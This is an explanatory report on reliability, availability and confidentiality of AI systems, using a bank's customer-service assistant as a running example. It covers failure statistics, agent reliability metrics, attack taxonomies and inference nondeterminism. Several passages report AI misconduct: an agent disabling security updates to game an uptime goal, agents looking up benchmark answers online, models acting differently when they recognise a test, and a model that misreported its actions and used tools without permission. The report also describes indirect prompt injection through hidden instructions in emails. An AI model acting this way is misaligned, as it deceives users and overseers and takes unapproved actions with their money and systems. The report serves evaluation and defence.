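# Reliability, availability and confidentiality of AI systems

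## What does it mean for an AI system to work as intended, stay available and keep data private?

Engineers defined reliability, availability and confidentiality for computer systems in general long before language models existed. A reliable system does its job without failing, an available one is ready when somebody needs it, and a confidential one does not disclose data to people who have no right to see it. AI complicates all three, mostly because nobody writes down the rules by which an AI system turns an input into an output.

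The stated aim of *Guidelines for secure AI system development* is AI systems which "function as intended, are available when needed, and work without revealing sensitive data". Sensitive data means information whose disclosure to the wrong person would cause harm or break a duty, such as personal records, business secrets and passwords. The wrong person, or unauthorised party, can be another customer of the same service. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the guidelines on 27 November 2023 with 21 other agencies, and 18 countries took part in all. The NCSC's announcement, *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI* by Claire W, linked them to the AI Safety Summit that Britain had hosted earlier that month.

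### Models, agents and a bank's assistant

The core of an AI system is a *model*, a large mathematical function that turns an input into an output. Its behaviour depends on its *weights*, often billions of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts step by step until the outputs fit many examples. A large language model (LLM) works on text, which software first splits into *tokens*, pieces about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. The model computes which token is likely to come next in a sequence, and the software picks one, appends it and repeats the process. Running a trained model to produce an output is called *inference*. The input text is the *prompt*, which usually includes instructions that the company deploying the model places before the user's question (the *system prompt*). Software may also add documents, database records or earlier parts of the conversation.

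An *agent* is a system in which a model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this process as a loop. The model's output selects a tool and specifies its inputs, ordinary software runs the tool, and the result goes back into the prompt for the next round.

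A bank might use an agent of this kind as its customer-service assistant. The assistant looks up account records, reads emails from customers, and can issue refunds. The bank rents the model from an outside developer and reaches it through an API, which lets one company's software call another's. Arrangements like this were a main concern of the 2023 guidelines.

In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States advised organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Using an assistant that opens account records and pays out money goes against that advice.

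An AI system is exposed to the usual software weaknesses, such as stolen passwords, unpatched servers and careless suppliers. The NCSC and its partners argue that machine learning adds others, because its central component recognises patterns without a programmer writing the rules. Exploiting these added weaknesses is called adversarial machine learning. Attackers can use it to degrade a model's predictions, take unauthorised actions or extract information about the model. They might corrupt the training data or user feedback (*data poisoning*), or feed the model text that overrides its instructions (*prompt injection*).

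Vassilev and colleagues attribute many weaknesses of LLM applications to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel. An email to a bank can contain the sentence "refund the last three charges", and nothing in the format marks it as text to read rather than an instruction to follow. They compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

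### Where the security triad fits badly

Security specialists usually sort harms under the *security triad* of confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines availability as "readiness for correct service", confidentiality as the absence of unauthorised disclosure, and integrity as the absence of improper alteration. Availability and confidentiality each match one of the agencies' goals, but "function as intended" matches none of the three. Integrity comes nearest, but it means only that nobody has altered the data, the model or the output, whether by accident or without authority, so a model that is exactly as its developer shipped it can still be wrong.

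*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes two failures, neither of which required an intruder. Air Canada's chatbot gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares, and a report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government contained nonexistent references and a fabricated court quotation, apparently generated by AI.

A model can also lose its integrity without its users seeing anything wrong. Someone who poisons its training data can leave a *backdoor*, a word or phrase that changes the model's behaviour when it appears in a prompt. Until that happens, the altered model may answer as well as the original would have.

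So "works as intended" needs a separate property. Avižienis and colleagues define one, reliability, which they include in dependability but not in security.

### Reliability and availability in numbers

*Reliability* is the probability that a system performs its intended function over a stated period under stated conditions. *Availability* is the share of time, or of requests, in which the system is ready and gives usable service. Adams (2017), in *Formulas*, a reference sheet from NASA, writes reliability as R(t), the probability of no failure between time 0 and time t. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ, then

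R(t) = e^(−λt), where λ = 1/MTBF

and MTBF is the mean time between failures. Availability in the long run is

A = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

where MTTR is the mean time to repair. Repair time counts in A and is absent from R(t), which is why a system can score well on either and badly on the other.

*Availability*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives the example of a system that fails every 150 days on average and takes an hour to repair. It works for 3,600 of every 3,601 hours, so its availability is 99.97%. An assistant that fails every hour on average and recovers in one second has the same availability, because it works for 3,600 of every 3,601 seconds. Its chance of running for eight hours without a failure is e^(−8), about one in 3,000.

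| Mean time between failures | Mean time to repair | Availability | Chance of an 8-hour day with no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 days | 1 hour | 99.97% | 99.8% |
| 1 hour | 1 second | 99.97% | 0.03% |
| 150 days | 30 days | 83.3% | 99.8% |

How much an interruption matters depends on the task. A customer asking about opening hours can repeat the question after a one-second break. A refund interrupted halfway may be paid twice, or be recorded but never reach the customer's account. Availability of 99.97% allows about two and a half hours of interruption a year. AWS lists cash-machine transactions in its strictest tier, 99.999%, which allows about five minutes.

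The exponential formula may not fit here. It assumes a constant failure rate, which Adams notes is suitable when failures come mainly from random outside stresses and the item's age makes no difference. Power cuts roughly meet that condition. But a language model that gets one clause of the bank's overdraft terms wrong will tend to get it wrong for every customer who asks about it, so its failures depend on what people ask and arrive in clusters.

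It can also be hard to tell whether an AI system is available. Avižienis and colleagues count any period of incorrect service as an outage, so an assistant that promptly quotes last year's fees to everybody is down by their definition. Monitoring software that checks only for a reply would still show it as fully available.

### Accidents and attacks

An accident, such as a model misreading overdraft terms, is what Avižienis and colleagues call a nonmalicious fault. Such faults include slips, incompetence, and deliberate decisions that turn out badly, often trade-offs to save money or keep a system fast. The purpose of a malicious fault may be to stop the service, access confidential information or modify the system.

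NIST's taxonomy covers the malicious side for AI. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by what the attacker is after:

- In an *availability breakdown* the attacker disrupts other people's access, for instance by sending the bank's assistant questions crafted to use up as much computation as possible.
- An *integrity violation* makes the system misperform in a way that suits the attacker. An email with hidden instructions triggers a refund, say. This is *indirect prompt injection*: the attacker never talks to the assistant and only plants text that the model will read.
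- A *privacy compromise* yields restricted information, such as another customer's transactions or the bank's system prompt.
- *Misuse enablement*, a category they add for generative AI, means getting round the owner's restrictions, perhaps to make the bank's assistant write scam letters.

Much of this damage can also happen without an attacker. A rush of customers on payday can overload the service, a misread fee table can produce a wrong refund, and a mix-up of account numbers can show one person another's balance. Vassilev and colleagues exclude inaccuracy and similar design flaws, so a bank that relied only on their list would have no plan for a failure like Air Canada's.

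Accidents and attacks need separate treatment. Operators can use past traffic to estimate how often accidents will happen. But an attacker searches for the one input in a million that works and then sends it a thousand times, so a low average failure rate gives little assurance against attacks.

An accidental flaw can still help an attacker. In one scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, a company gives its customer-support agent broad access at start-up, and the agent keeps relying on stored permission decisions. This design mistake may do no harm for years, until somebody breaks into a third-party scheduling component and gets from there to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

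### Whose intention?

To judge whether a system is reliable, somebody has to define its intended function. A written specification largely defines the function of a lift or a cash machine. Even then, Avižienis and colleagues point out that a service can comply with its specification and still be unacceptable to its users, because the specification did not describe what the system was for. People may recognise the failure only from its consequences, and Avižienis and colleagues write that failures can be "subjective and disputable".

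Learned behaviour makes this worse, because training supplies part of the specification. Vassilev and colleagues describe a typical sequence in which the model learns to predict the next token in raw internet text, then trains on answers that people have labelled as ideal, and then on people's comparisons between answers. The developer therefore conveys what it wants through many examples and preferences, probably few of them about this bank's overdraft fees. The bank adds its own instructions in a system prompt, written in ordinary English. The customer has seen none of this and expects a bank's assistant to be right about the bank.

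Suppose a customer complains about a £35 fee that the bank charged correctly. The developer trained the model to be helpful, and the system prompt includes an instruction to settle complaints quickly and refund fees "where appropriate". The assistant refunds the £35. The customer is delighted and the complaint closes in a minute. The bank's accountants regard the payment as an error, but that would be hard to prove from the written instructions.

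The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a starker case, which they call *specification gaming*. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require reboots. This meets the goal as written but defeats its purpose. The centre and its partners also treat misreadings of vague or poorly defined tasks as a common risk, and the £35 refund looks more like one of those.

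Responsibility, like intention, is divided among several parties. The NCSC and its partners observe that users, including companies that build on somebody else's model, often cannot see enough of the system to judge its risks. They want the providers of AI components to take responsibility for security further down the supply chain. That is a reasonable rule for weaknesses in the model, but only the bank can decide what "where appropriate" means.

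### What a reliability claim needs

Pan and colleagues argue that a claim of reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions (which they call the "operational envelope") and documented evidence. By this standard, the bank would need to provide all three when it calls its assistant reliable.

The definition of failure has to cover conduct as well as results. If an assistant refunds the right amount but opens a stranger's account in the process, it has still failed. It also seems right to count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported and declines to answer or passes the case to a person, provided the reliability claim limits how often this may happen. Without that limit, an assistant that handed every case to a person would never fail.

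A system's operating conditions include its users, the kinds of input it receives, the tools it uses, and any hostile behaviour it has to withstand. Evidence that it works as intended under these conditions comes from tests before release and monitoring afterwards. That evidence goes out of date when the model, the prompt, the documents or the tools change.

Average accuracy on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, does not show that a system meets any of these demands. It does not measure how likely the whole system is to behave correctly, without unacceptable side effects, over repeated use. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician accepts it and does the wrong work, although no single component appears to have failed.

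For the bank's assistant a claim might read as follows, with invented figures:

> On a day with up to 2,000 conversations, the assistant has at least a 95% chance of committing no serious failure. A serious failure is a refund that the fee policy does not allow; a false statement about a balance, fee or deadline; disclosure of a customer's records to somebody else; or use of a record that the conversation did not call for. Handing a case to staff is not a failure, as long as this happens in no more than one conversation in ten. The claim holds for logged-in personal customers writing in English, for refunds of up to £50, and for the model version, system prompt and tools in use on 1 December. It assumes that some incoming emails will contain hostile instructions. The evidence is a test on past conversations and staged attacks, and a weekly review of a random sample of live conversations.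 It lapses when the bank or the developer changes any of the conditions under which the claim holds.

This demanding standard would allow about one serious failure in 39,000 conversations if failures were independent. An assistant that got 99% of conversations right would fail 20 times a day. The sentence about hostile emails is the hardest to support, because testers can't draw a fair sample of future attackers as they can of customers.

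### Guarantees, and measures that only lower risk

How confidently the bank can make such a claim depends on the kind of assurance it has. A mathematical proof, a statistical bound and a contractual promise can each be called a *guarantee*, but each holds only under its stated assumptions.

A proof establishes that something cannot happen, and the bank can have one for simple properties of its system. If every refund has to pass through a short piece of ordinary code that rejects amounts over £50, an engineer can prove that no single refund exceeds £50, whatever text the model produces. The proof would not rule out a mistaken refund of £40, or ten such refunds totalling £400.

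Vassilev and colleagues contrast machine learning with cryptography, where designers can often prove an algorithm secure under certain conditions. No comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms, and researchers have begun to publish impossibility results that show limits on what common defences can achieve.

If testers draw 3,000 conversations at random from the assistant's traffic and find no failures, they can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. To support a bound of one in 39,000, they would need roughly 117,000 conversations without a failure. These statistical bounds assume that future traffic resembles the sample, and an attacker will deliberately send traffic that doesn't.

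A contractual promise, by contrast, entitles the bank to compensation after a failure. For example, the developer might promise to keep its service available 99.9% of the time and owe the bank a credit if it falls short. The bank's customers would still have to wait during an outage.

Many of the protections for an AI system fit none of these descriptions. Filters for malicious text, extra training against prompt injection and firm wording in the system prompt make failures rarer, but nobody can say in advance by how much. Vassilev and colleagues write that developers adopt many such defences because they appear to work in practice, and that new attack techniques may defeat them. A filter that stops nine in ten malicious emails is useful, but the bank cannot know whether it will stop as large a share next month.

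The NCSC and its partners claimed only that their advice would "help reduce the overall risk". By 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners were telling organisations to assume that AI agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise reversible actions and limits on damage over efficiency. The bank, for example, could hold every refund for a day so that a clerk can cancel it before the money moves.

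## How is reliable behaviour measured?

The usual summary of an AI agent's performance is its average accuracy, the share of test tasks it completes correctly. Two agents with the same average accuracy can differ in how consistently they succeed. Suppose a bank tests two agents on a large set of customer requests, and each gets 90% right. The first always succeeds on 90% of the requests and always fails on the rest. The second has a 90% chance of success on every request, each time it tries. If the bank runs every request eight times, the first agent gets 90% of them right all eight times, while the second does so for about 43% (0.9^8).

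Bank staff can learn which requests the steady assistant gets wrong (perhaps those about joint accounts) and handle those themselves. They can't do this for the erratic assistant, but a customer who gets a wrong answer from it can ask again and will probably get a right one. Asking again only helps if the customer notices the mistake before any money has moved.

### One success, or success every time

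Researchers who repeat tasks report the results as pass@k or pass^k. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k do. For a task with success probability p on each independent attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

and the score for a whole test is the average over its tasks. With k = 8 the steady assistant scores 90% on both measures. The erratic one scores more than 99.99% on pass@8 and 43% on pass^8.

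Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, suits work where an easy check can identify a good attempt, such as when a programmer runs tests on eight candidate repairs. A bank should use pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, for its customer service assistant, because customers get whatever the assistant does first and a correct second refund doesn't undo a wrong one.

Average accuracy gives only a range for pass^k. If the average is a, pass^k lies between a^k and a, so a system with 90% accuracy could have a pass^8 anywhere from 43% to 90%. Testers have to repeat tasks to narrow this range. If four of five runs of a task succeed, for example, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain only successes, so the usual estimate of pass^2 for that task is 6/10.

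### Four properties and their formulas

Repeating tasks still doesn't measure how well an agent copes with faults, whether its confidence predicts its success or how bad its mistakes are. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) identifies four concerns that recur in how aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and other safety-critical industries treat reliability: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. It turns these into twelve metrics for AI agents, each running from 0 to 1.

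None of the twelve metrics is a reliability in the classical sense, so a score of 0.87 doesn't represent an 87% probability. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the classical calculation needs an agreed definition of failure, a known mix of demands and fixed operating conditions, and that agents generally have none of these yet. They offer the metrics as a "working operationalization".

| Metric | What testers do | Score |
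|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Run each task several times and record its success rate p | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)² |
| Robustness | Repeat the tasks with faults, altered data formats or reworded requests | Accuracy under the change ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Calibration | Group tasks by the agent's stated confidence | 1 − average gap between confidence and success rate, weighted by group size |
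| Brier score | Compare each confidence c (0 to 1) with the outcome y (0 or 1) | 1 − average of (c − y)² |
| Safety | Judge which runs broke a rule, and how seriously | 1 − (share of runs with a violation × their average severity) |

A task that succeeds 90% of the time scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64 for outcome consistency, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. A task that succeeds only 10% of the time also scores (2 × 0.1 − 1)² = 0.64. The metric counts steady failure as much as steady success, so it is only useful alongside accuracy. The steady assistant scores a perfect 1 on every request, including the tenth it never gets right. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard, the least accurate of 15 agents completes 17% of tasks and scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, while the most accurate completes 80% and scores 0.85.

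The Princeton team adopted this formula after four readers independently spotted an error in its preprint. The preprint used a variance estimate meant for inferring the spread of a wider population from a small sample, and for pass-or-fail data it overstated the spread. Any task with mixed results came out below zero and the software rounded it up to zero, so four successes in five scored the same as three. The new formula describes the observed runs correctly, but with few runs it tends to score the agent too high. Over five runs, a task the agent has a 50% chance of passing will score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

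Consistency also covers the actions an agent takes and the resources it uses. One metric compares how often each type of action occurs in different runs, and another compares the order of the actions. If the bank's assistant looks up the account, checks the policy and issues a refund in one run, but checks the policy first in the next, the mix of actions is identical and scores 1. The order scores 0.33, because turning one sequence into the other takes two edits out of a possible three. An auditor might care about the change in order even when both refunds are right. The resource metric falls as cost, time or the number of tool calls varies more between runs of the same task.

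Robustness is an agent's success rate under disrupted conditions divided by its normal success rate. An agent that completes 80% of tasks normally and 72% when tools fail scores 0.9. If a request for a customer's transactions times out, a robust assistant tries again or says that the records are unavailable, while a brittle one tells the customer that there were no transactions. Because the score is relative to normal performance, very weak agents can do well on it, and the agent with 17% accuracy has a perfect 1.00 for robustness to faults.

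To measure predictability, the testers asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task. An agent is well *calibrated* if, for example, it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks to which it gives 80% confidence. The bank could then let the assistant act alone above some level of confidence and send everything else to staff. But calibration isn't enough for this, because an assistant that gives 90% confidence to every reply and gets 90% of them right is perfectly calibrated, yet the bank can't tell which replies to check. The assistant also needs good *discrimination*, which is the chance that a random success has higher confidence than a random failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination.

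Safety here covers only how often an agent breaks a rule and how much harm follows. A language model acts as judge, and each violation counts as 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on its severity. If 6% of an assistant's conversations contain a violation and the average severity is 0.5, the assistant scores 1 − 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.97. An agent that obeys the rules in 99 conversations and causes a catastrophe in the hundredth would still score about 0.99, so Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score, which averages the other three properties, and recommend treating it as a hard limit.

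### What the Princeton tests found

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service. The agent talks to a customer, consults a database, and changes bookings or issues refunds, which is close to what a bank's assistant does. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26. Errors in the answer key distort accuracy scores, and they also make an agent look overconfident when it is confident in a correct answer that gets marked wrong.

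Each agent attempted every task five times. The testers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks the next token, to zero where they could, though outputs still vary a little at that setting. They also reworded each task in five ways, changed the names and formats in the tools' interfaces, and, with a probability of 0.2, injected faults such as failed logins.

Accuracy rose steeply over 24 months of model releases, while overall reliability improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways of solving a problem.

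Recent models are noticeably better calibrated and break fewer rules, and most of their violations are of low or moderate severity. The most common violation in customer service, for all models, was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Most models also cope well with injected faults and altered formats. Some still perform worse when a request is reworded, which is odd given how well they handle real technical failures. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse.

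Whether the overall improvement is small depends partly on how one reads the scale. The lowest-ranked agent on the dashboard scores 0.69 overall and the highest 0.87, a difference of more than half the distance from 0.69 to a perfect score. But most of the improvement comes from predictability, which rises from 0.43 to 0.84 between those two agents. Consistency rises from 0.72 to 0.82, and robustness from 0.92 to 0.94.

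Predictability also depends on accuracy, although the team describes its metrics as independent of it. The overall score uses the Brier score for predictability, and an agent that reported certainty on every task would get a Brier score equal to its accuracy. The three agents with accuracies of 79% to 80% have Brier scores of 0.80 or 0.81. They would have scored at least 0.83 by reporting 80% confidence on every task. The most accurate agent's discrimination score is 0.54, so its confidence is almost useless for deciding which of its answers a person should check.

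### Would better models be reliable anyway?

One objection is that reliability comes with capability, since a model that is always right is also always consistent and can truthfully claim complete certainty. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfectly accurate models, but they argue that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers will keep writing harder benchmarks. Below perfect accuracy, two equally accurate models can still differ in reliability as much as the steady and the erratic assistant do.

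The objection has some force even below 100%. At 99% average accuracy, pass^8 can't fall below 92%, which leaves less room for inconsistency. The six most accurate agents on the dashboard also have the six highest overall reliability scores, though part of that overlap follows from the link between accuracy and the Brier score. But 99% is far short of what is needed from an assistant that can be allowed only one serious failure in tens of thousands of conversations.

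Another complaint is that some of the properties aren't always desirable. A brainstorming tool should give varied answers, and an agent that tries several routes may get round obstacles that stop a more rigid one. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can drop or reweight the metrics that don't suit their purpose.

The team lists several limitations. The two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and each agent ran in only one software framework per benchmark. The language model used to judge safety can be wrong. The choice of metrics is partly subjective, and a temperature of zero may make agents look more consistent than they are at the settings that give the best accuracy. The team tested natural variation and accidental faults but not attacks, so a high robustness score is not evidence that an assistant will resist hidden instructions in an email.

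The models are also no longer the latest, as OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6 Astra. The newest on the dashboard, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, were added to the study late, as was Gemini 3.1 Pro. Princeton reports that all four followed the earlier pattern, in which accuracy jumped while reliability improved much more slowly. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

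*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the independent evaluator METR, covers newer models. It measures capability, mainly through the *time horizon*, the length of task (in the working time of a skilled person) that a model completes half the time. It finds rapid improvement, but a 50% success rate does not show how consistently a model completes the same task, which a bank would want to know. A model with that rate could succeed eight times in a row on half of such tasks or on fewer than 1% of them.

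METR also tested models on work that software can't check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Software can check some of an assistant's work, such as the amount of a refund against a fee table, but it can't as easily check whether an explanation of overdraft terms would mislead a customer.

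### How much testing a claim needs

Suppose the bank wants to show that its assistant commits a serious failure in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent conversations would be 0.999^n. The bank needs enough conversations to bring this down to 5%:

0.999^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

About 3,000 conversations without a failure support, at 95% confidence, the claim that the assistant fails in at most one conversation in 1,000. If it failed more often than that, it would complete 3,000 conversations without a failure less than one time in twenty. For other small rates, the required number is roughly 3 divided by the rate. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 conversations, and two raise it to about 6,300. The bank also has to fix the size of the test in advance, because testers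 who continue until the record looks good enough will eventually get a lucky stretch.

If a person needs five minutes to check a conversation, checking 3,000 takes 250 hours. Checking the 117,000 that would support a rate of one in 39,000 takes 9,750 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Rabanser and colleagues note that aviation regulators aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Showing that by testing alone would take about three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure.

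A language model can check conversations faster than people can, but every failure it misses weakens the result. If it catches only half of all serious failures, finding none in 3,000 conversations supports the claim that the rate of serious failures is at most 1 in 500.

Repeated runs of the same task don't count as separate evidence either. If an assistant gets the same result each time it repeats a task, running 26 tasks a hundred times each gives 2,600 results but covers only 26 kinds of request. Even if every run succeeded, the bank could conclude with 95% confidence only that the assistant fails on less than about 11% of requests. Success on all 165 GAIA tasks would lower that limit to 1.8%. A good test therefore needs repeated runs to measure how erratic an assistant is, and a wide range of tasks to measure how often it fails.

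### When a clean record misleads

The calculation assumes that the test is a fair sample of later use. Suppose the assistant fails in 0.05% of routine conversations and in 2% of those about the account of someone who has died. If 1% of the tested conversations are about such accounts, the overall failure rate is about 0.07%, which is below 1 in 1,000. The bank then directs all bereaved customers to the assistant, and the share of conversations about such accounts rises to 20%. The assistant has not changed, but its overall failure rate is now 0.44%, about six times as high as in the test.

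Results on benchmarks and in daily work can differ by much more than this. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark with OpenAI's and Google's figures on their internal use of AI. At a success rate of 80%, the estimated task length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough because they compare extrapolations with figures for a different kind of task, and they don't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. They suggest that a bank should test AI systems on its own customers' requests.

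A clean record also goes out of date when the system changes, and Pan and colleagues advise retesting every part that a change affects. A bank that adjusts its system prompt every week can hardly run 3,000 new conversations each time, but it can rerun a fixed set of earlier failures. OpenAI does this for GPT-6 Astra, using jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's restrictions) from previous rounds of testing. A regression test of this kind can show that an old fault has come back, but it doesn't bound the rate of new ones.

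The hardest assumption to check is that the model behaves in the test as it would in service. A model that recognises a test may act differently, and then even a perfectly representative sample of requests is weak evidence of how it behaves in service. The Princeton team found a similar problem when it audited the software around the GAIA benchmark. The paths of attached files contained the benchmark's name, and a folder open to the agent held the correct answers. In many cases agents went straight to a website that hosted a copy of GAIA and looked up the answers. The team removed the name and the answers and blocked the common copies. It could detect the lookups because website visits leave a record. If a model were simply more careful about refunds when a conversation looked staged, the test records would show only good behaviour. More test conversations of the same kind wouldn't help,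 but comparing the results with a random sample of live conversations might.

### Tests as a condition of release

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a closed pilot to live service. The minimum should depend on whether someone checks the agent's work. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful to a programmer who reviews every suggestion, but it would be unacceptable as a bank's assistant that pays out refunds on its own.

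Developers apply such conditions to whole models. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra lists a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", where alignment means how well a model keeps to what people want of it. In September 2026, test results stopped a public release. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). OpenAI confirmed this the same day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

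GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier OpenAI models at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas and wasn't reliable enough to release safely. It was more deceptive and did not always tell users the truth about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. In a bank, such a model might tell a customer that it had stopped a payment when it hadn't, or issue a refund that nobody had approved. Its average accuracy could still be higher than that of the model it replaced.

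## Why can a deployed model behave differently from the one that was tested?

When a bank tests its assistant, it tests the model's weights together with the software that runs them, the chips that software runs on and the instructions the model is given. After release, the weights may stay the same while the software, chips or instructions change. Somebody may also have tampered with the weights or the training data before the test, in a way that ordinary tests don't reveal.

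### Identical requests, different answers

A model can answer the same request in different ways even when nothing is broken. Some of this variation is deliberate, since the software normally picks tokens partly at random. Setting the temperature to zero removes that randomness by making the software always take the most likely token, but the answers still vary because of rounding.

Computers store a model's numbers in *floating-point* form, with a limited number of significant digits and an exponent. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then loses the second 4 the same way. If it adds the two 4s first, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. A common 16-bit format for language models keeps only two to three decimal digits, and each layer of a model computes sums with thousands of terms.

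Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, traces the variation to the number of requests that a server handles at once. The server collects requests from different customers into a *batch* and runs them together on a graphics processor (GPU), a chip with many cores. The effect builds up in steps:

1. A large batch provides enough work for every core, so each core can compute whole sums from start to finish.
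2. A small batch would leave some cores idle. The *kernel*, the small program that does the arithmetic on the GPU, may then split each sum among several cores and add up the partial results.
3. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding, and the model's scores for the possible next tokens shift slightly.
4. The top token usually stays on top. If two tokens are nearly tied, though, they can swap places, and the software picks the other one.
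5. The model continues from a different text, and the rest of the answer may go another way.

A customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment, though it contains nothing from their messages. *Mixture-of-experts* models pass each token through only some of their parts, and according to *DiFR* (2025), the choice of parts can also depend on the other requests in the batch.

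Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers repeated the test with *batch-invariant* kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

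Making answers repeatable slows the system down. In a separate test on a much smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after some tuning. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% in SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, and recommends the repeatable mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. One customer's need for repeatable answers can also slow down other customers' requests. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 11 requests together, only one of which needed a repeatable answer, and output fell from 931 tokens a second to 415. Their system generates text at full speed, replays it in fixed-size blocks for the requests that need repeatability, and goes back to the last matching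 token if the two versions differ. More than half of requests never need this correction.

A bank would probably want repeatable answers for audits and tests rather than for every chat. If a customer disputes a refusal from March, staff could replay the conversation exactly, provided they have kept the full prompt, the model version and the serving software, and can use the same type of GPU. The GPU type matters because different types add numbers in different orders. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, cite earlier tests in which accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9% across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size.

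Their remedy fixes the order of addition on every GPU. The main matrix calculations then came out identical to the last bit on three generations of NVIDIA chips, in all seven cases they tried. This assurance is close to a proof if each chip follows the standard rules of arithmetic, but it doesn't cover the whole model. Cooper and colleagues also found a much simpler cause of variation. One model's template put the current date in the system prompt, so when a test ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts gave different outputs on different GPUs, although the outputs would otherwise have matched.

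Repeatable answers can still be wrong, but repeatability helps engineers find faults. When healthy systems give identical results, any difference means that something has changed or broken.

### Three faults at Anthropic

Like rounding, faults in the serving software can do damage without triggering an error message, and the damage can be far greater. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three such faults that overlapped during the previous weeks.

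From 5 August, a routing error sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming version with room for a million tokens of input. At first this affected 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers increased the number misrouted, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. The routing was "sticky", so a customer whose first request went to the wrong server was likely to have the next ones go there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

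On 25 August engineers introduced a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some people who asked a question in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some programmers got code with obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

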